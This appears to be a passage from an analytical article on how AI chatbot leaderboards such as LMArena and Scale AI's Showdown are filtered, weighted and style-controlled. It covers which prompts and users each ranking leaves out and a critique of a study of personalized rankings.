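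Filtering gives each remaining vote more influence. In an expert subset with 550 votes for a model, the same surprising defeat would lower its score by 1.2 points instead of 0.07. The greater weight of each vote also makes manipulation easier. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. On the Expert leaderboard, the same number of fake votes would have about 18 times as much weight. An attacker without expertise could cast them by submitting prompts that the labelling model classifies as expert-level.

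## Which uses and users does each remedy leave out?

The Hard Prompts and Expert rankings cover only part of what people ask, and more votes would make them more precise without changing that. Roughly 60% of Arena's prompts in 2025 qualified for neither, so a model can lead both rankings and still give worse answers than its rivals to everyday questions.

### What people ask

LMArena labelled the prompts that visitors sent in the early summer of 2025:

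| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Conversation with several turns | 17.8% |
| Longer than 500 tokens | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Maths | 6.9% |

A prompt can belong to several of these categories or to none. Li and colleagues, for example, do not count "write a thank-you email" as creative writing, though they do count a request for a humorously sarcastic one. The plain request is also too simple for the Hard Prompts category, so it probably counts only towards the overall ranking.

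The 11.7% for creative writing therefore understates how often people want help with text. When LMArena sorted prompts by occupational field, about 25% fell under writing, literature and language, compared with 28% under software.

People on Scale AI's chat platform asked for technical help less often. Coding made up 12.4% of the Showdown prompts, and Scale AI classified another 4.0% as reasoning. Most prompts were rated 3 or lower on Scale AI's difficulty scale. Asking for the capital of France is a 1, while asking for the world's ten largest companies, with an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of the top five, is a 3. Some prompts rated 3 might therefore pass Arena's hard filter.

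The two coding shares aren't strictly comparable because Arena's classifier looks for code and programming terms in the prompt and the answers, while Scale AI puts each prompt into a single category. Definitions matter even more for casual conversation. Scale AI's technical report lists "chitchat" among the common kinds of Showdown prompt, but Gu and colleagues put it below 5% of use. They analysed prompts from outside the battles and used only four categories, the largest being problem solving. If the lower figure is right, the filters exclude more prompts about everyday advice and writing than chitchat.

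According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), other platforms draw mostly tech enthusiasts, while Scale AI's contributors come from more than 100 countries. But Showdown's voters still aren't a cross-section of the public, since their median age is 31 and only 7.4% are 55 or older.

Arena received prompts in more than 100 languages in 2025, and slightly more than half were in English. On Showdown, English accounted for 64.8%, followed by Spanish with 9.2% and Japanese with 3.6%.

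The mix of prompts on Arena has become more technical. The shares of hard and coding prompts rose in 2025 while creative writing fell, and the direct-chat battles that Arena began to count in May 2026 also skew technical. Even the overall ranking now gives casual requests less weight than before.

### What each selection drops

The Hard Prompts category excludes most simple requests, including short factual questions, brief emails and small talk. Requests for poems and stories can qualify, but they must also meet nearly all of the technical criteria. The Expert filter also drops practical questions, such as one from a 27-year-old with little time and a limited diet who asked whether kalari, an Indian martial art, was useful for self-defence.

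The occupational leaderboards restore some of this range, but only eight of LMArena's 23 fields have one. Education, travel, food preparation and the visual arts are among the fields without one.

Restricting votes to experts also changes which questions count toward the ranking. In Gu and colleagues' data, healthcare professionals wrote 11.0% of all health questions but only 2.5% of those about sleep and fatigue. If only they could vote on health questions, sleep and fatigue would have less than a quarter of their present weight in the ranking. Questions about visas and citizenship would lose more than half their weight in a legal ranking by legal professionals. A panel of healthcare professionals may judge medical answers well, but its ranking would underrepresent some of the topics patients ask about.

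Web-development arenas cover a small part of programming. They leave out requests that don't produce a web page, such as one Chatbot Arena visitor's request for a script to list a computer's available audio outputs. They also leave out spreadsheet formulas and microcontroller code, which people outside the software professions ask about relatively often.

Some work on web applications is also invisible to voters. LMArena's announcement of Code Arena described models that refactor complex systems, which means reorganising the code without changing what the program does. A voter who only tries the application sees no difference when a model does this well, so can't reward it.

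Arena-Hard-Auto is narrower still, since its original prompts are all hard, in English and single-turn. Only about 15% of Arena's prompts would meet all three conditions if half are in English, 82% are single-turn, 37% are hard, and these properties are independent. The original prompts also predate the test's release in April 2024, so they can't test how models handle newer software or events.

Version 2.0 adds creative writing. Li and colleagues acknowledged the lack of other languages before it came out, so anyone who wants to use version 2.0 for another language would first need to check that its prompts include that language. An English ranking is not always a good substitute. In their earlier comparison of Arena's language rankings, the Korean ranking correlated less with the others, while the rankings for Latin-based languages were more alike.

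### Leading the filtered lists and losing elsewhere

Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points on hard prompts, which make up 37% of the total, and trails by 40 points on the rest. Averaged over all prompts, B leads by about 3 points, so the two models look nearly equal in the overall ranking. The Hard Prompts ranking puts A well ahead, and the Coding and Expert rankings may do the same because they contain many of the same prompts. But someone who asks only simple questions would prefer B's answer 56% of the time.

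LMArena's scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 show a milder form of this pattern. Grok led by 5 points on general prompts, and Opus led by 105 on expert prompts. If the general scores cover all prompts and 5.5% of these are expert-level, Grok must have led by about 11 points on the non-expert prompts. Opus would win about 48% of battles on those prompts, so a user who chose it from the Expert ranking would lose little by using it for them.

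Models can also be good at some kinds of task and weak at others. Li and colleagues compared o1-mini with models of similar overall strength and found that it did much better on maths and hard prompts but poorly on creative writing. Yi-Lightning handled complex prompts well but was weaker at following basic instructions. A developer that relied on the Hard Prompts ranking could have missed both weaknesses.

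However, Li and colleagues found that the category rankings correlate fairly highly, so a model near the top for hard prompts is unlikely to be near the bottom for easy ones. A filtered ranking is therefore a reasonable way to rule out weak models, but the leading models could easily change places even when the correlation across the whole list is high.

Reweighting could adjust the mix without discarding votes. To match Showdown's share of coding prompts, for instance, Arena could multiply the weight of each coding vote by 12.4/25.8, or 0.48, and the weight of every other vote by 87.6/74.2, or 1.18. These unequal weights would reduce precision only as much as losing about 9% of the votes.

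LMArena has tried something similar by giving its eight largest occupational fields equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in that ranking with 1450 points, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth with 1439. On expert prompts, Sonnet led Gemini 1501 to 1465. The intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the reversal may be partly chance. Reweighting also can't add prompts nobody submitted, or make Arena's visitors resemble the general public.

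### The personal rankings of 115 users

Even a ranking based on a perfectly representative mix of prompts would average over people who want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) examined how much this matters by calculating a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. These users each had at least 25 battles in the public 2023 data and made up less than 1% of the 13,383 people in the dataset. All the prompts were in English.

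Each user's ranking was calculated with both Elo and Bradley-Terry, then correlated with the ranking from all votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users have preferences fundamentally different from the crowd's and that a single ranking is misleading for choosing a model. The Bradley-Terry results look especially dramatic, since 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

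However, both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why one gives 0.43 and the other 0.04. The gap is probably due to small samples. Users averaged 59 prompts each across 20 models, or about six battles per model. Under the study's settings, a model gains 16 Elo points for winning a single even match, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit can give even a weak model an extremely high score if it wins its only battle.

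Noise would lower the Elo correlations too. With six battles, a model's score has a standard error of about 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 120 points, the personal rankings would correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.64 on average, even if every user shared the crowd's taste. Ties and users with fewer votes would lower that figure further. Real differences between people may also have contributed to the observed 0.43, but the study can't show how large they are.

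Gârbacea and colleagues' significance tests don't resolve this, because they compare the correlations with zero. It would be better to compare them with the correlations for 115 artificial users, each given as many votes as one of the real users, drawn at random from the whole crowd. If the artificial users' rankings also had an average correlation of 0.43, there would be no sign of personal taste. If their average was much higher, the difference would show how far real users disagree.

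The evidence that users ask different things is firmer. One user's questions fell into only four main topic clusters, with a focus on history and government, while another's covered more than 20 topics. Their writing also differed. Some wrote complete, formal sentences and others typed fragments with little punctuation. (This is the style of the prompts, not of the answers, so the study doesn't measure whether some users like long or heavily formatted answers more than others do.)

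Gârbacea and colleagues then tried to predict each user's model scores from topics and writing style. Their error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than if they had predicted the average scores for everyone. But they trained the predictor on 97 users, with 778 variables each, and tested it on 18. They also chose the design that worked best on those 18 users, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

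One proposal is to publish separate rankings for different types of user, such as people who ask technical questions formally and people who explore creative topics casually. The Hard Prompts ranking could be one of these, as long as readers don't mistake it for a purer version of the overall ranking.

### Is style part of what people want?

Some people object to removing the influence of style at all. When Li and colleagues introduced the Creative Writing category, they described its results as innately dependent on human preference. One of their example prompts is to describe the colour yellow as if it were a texture. There is no correct answer, and a flat description would be worse even if it contained the same ideas. Someone who wants comfort after a bad week may care about tone more than advice. A ranking that ignored such preferences would be wrong about which model people would rather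 use.

Scale AI takes the opposite view, that style control is crucial to measuring "core model capabilities". A model that wins by writing more has not necessarily solved more problems, and rewarding it encourages developers to make every answer longer. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because ranking models by what people prefer may produce a different order from ranking them by what they can do.

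Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 didn't consistently format its answers in markdown when accessed through OpenAI's API, and decided to show voters the raw output. Correcting for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. The uncorrected ranking would be more useful to someone who has to read the raw answers, since the poor layout is part of what they get. A company building its own product could tell o3 to format its answers, so the corrected ranking may be more useful to it.

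The objection also applies less to Arena's current style control than it would to a broader one. A poem can still win through its imagery or rhythm, which the control doesn't measure. If Arena also controlled for tone and varied vocabulary, it would discount much of what distinguishes good writing from bad. But even controlling for length can be a problem in fiction, because a reader who asks for a story may want a longer one.

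Filtering out creative and casual prompts doesn't settle this dispute. It removes the prompts where style most deserves to count, but voters can still reward style on technical questions, where it has less to do with the quality of the answer.

### Easy questions with hidden errors

The discarded prompts also include many on which style may have the most influence, because good models often answer simple questions about equally well.

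Scale AI's data fit this explanation, since Claude's thinking versions had an advantage on difficult prompts but only a small one on easier prompts. If extra reasoning rarely improves an easy answer, voters have less substance to base their choice on. This doesn't prove that they choose by style, since they may instead declare a tie or choose at random.

The danger is in questions that are easy to ask and answer but hard for the user to check. Gu and colleagues' examples include a person asking what to do about a clogged drain. Suppose one answer gives neat, numbered steps but recommends an acid drain cleaner after bleach, a combination that can release toxic chlorine gas, while the other answer is plain and safe. The user votes before trying either and may well choose the first.

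Sleep advice has a similar problem, because it may take weeks to find out whether it works and nearly everyone who asks is a layperson. A hard-prompt filter would drop many of these questions, which would remove the bad votes from the ranking without making the answers any safer for the people who ask.

Arena could measure how often this happens by having specialists check answers to easy prompts and selecting 400 battles in which exactly one answer contained a serious error. The share won by the faulty answer would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. If faulty answers won more often when they were longer or more heavily formatted than when they were plainer, that would suggest that style helps them win. Randomising their formatting would provide stronger evidence.
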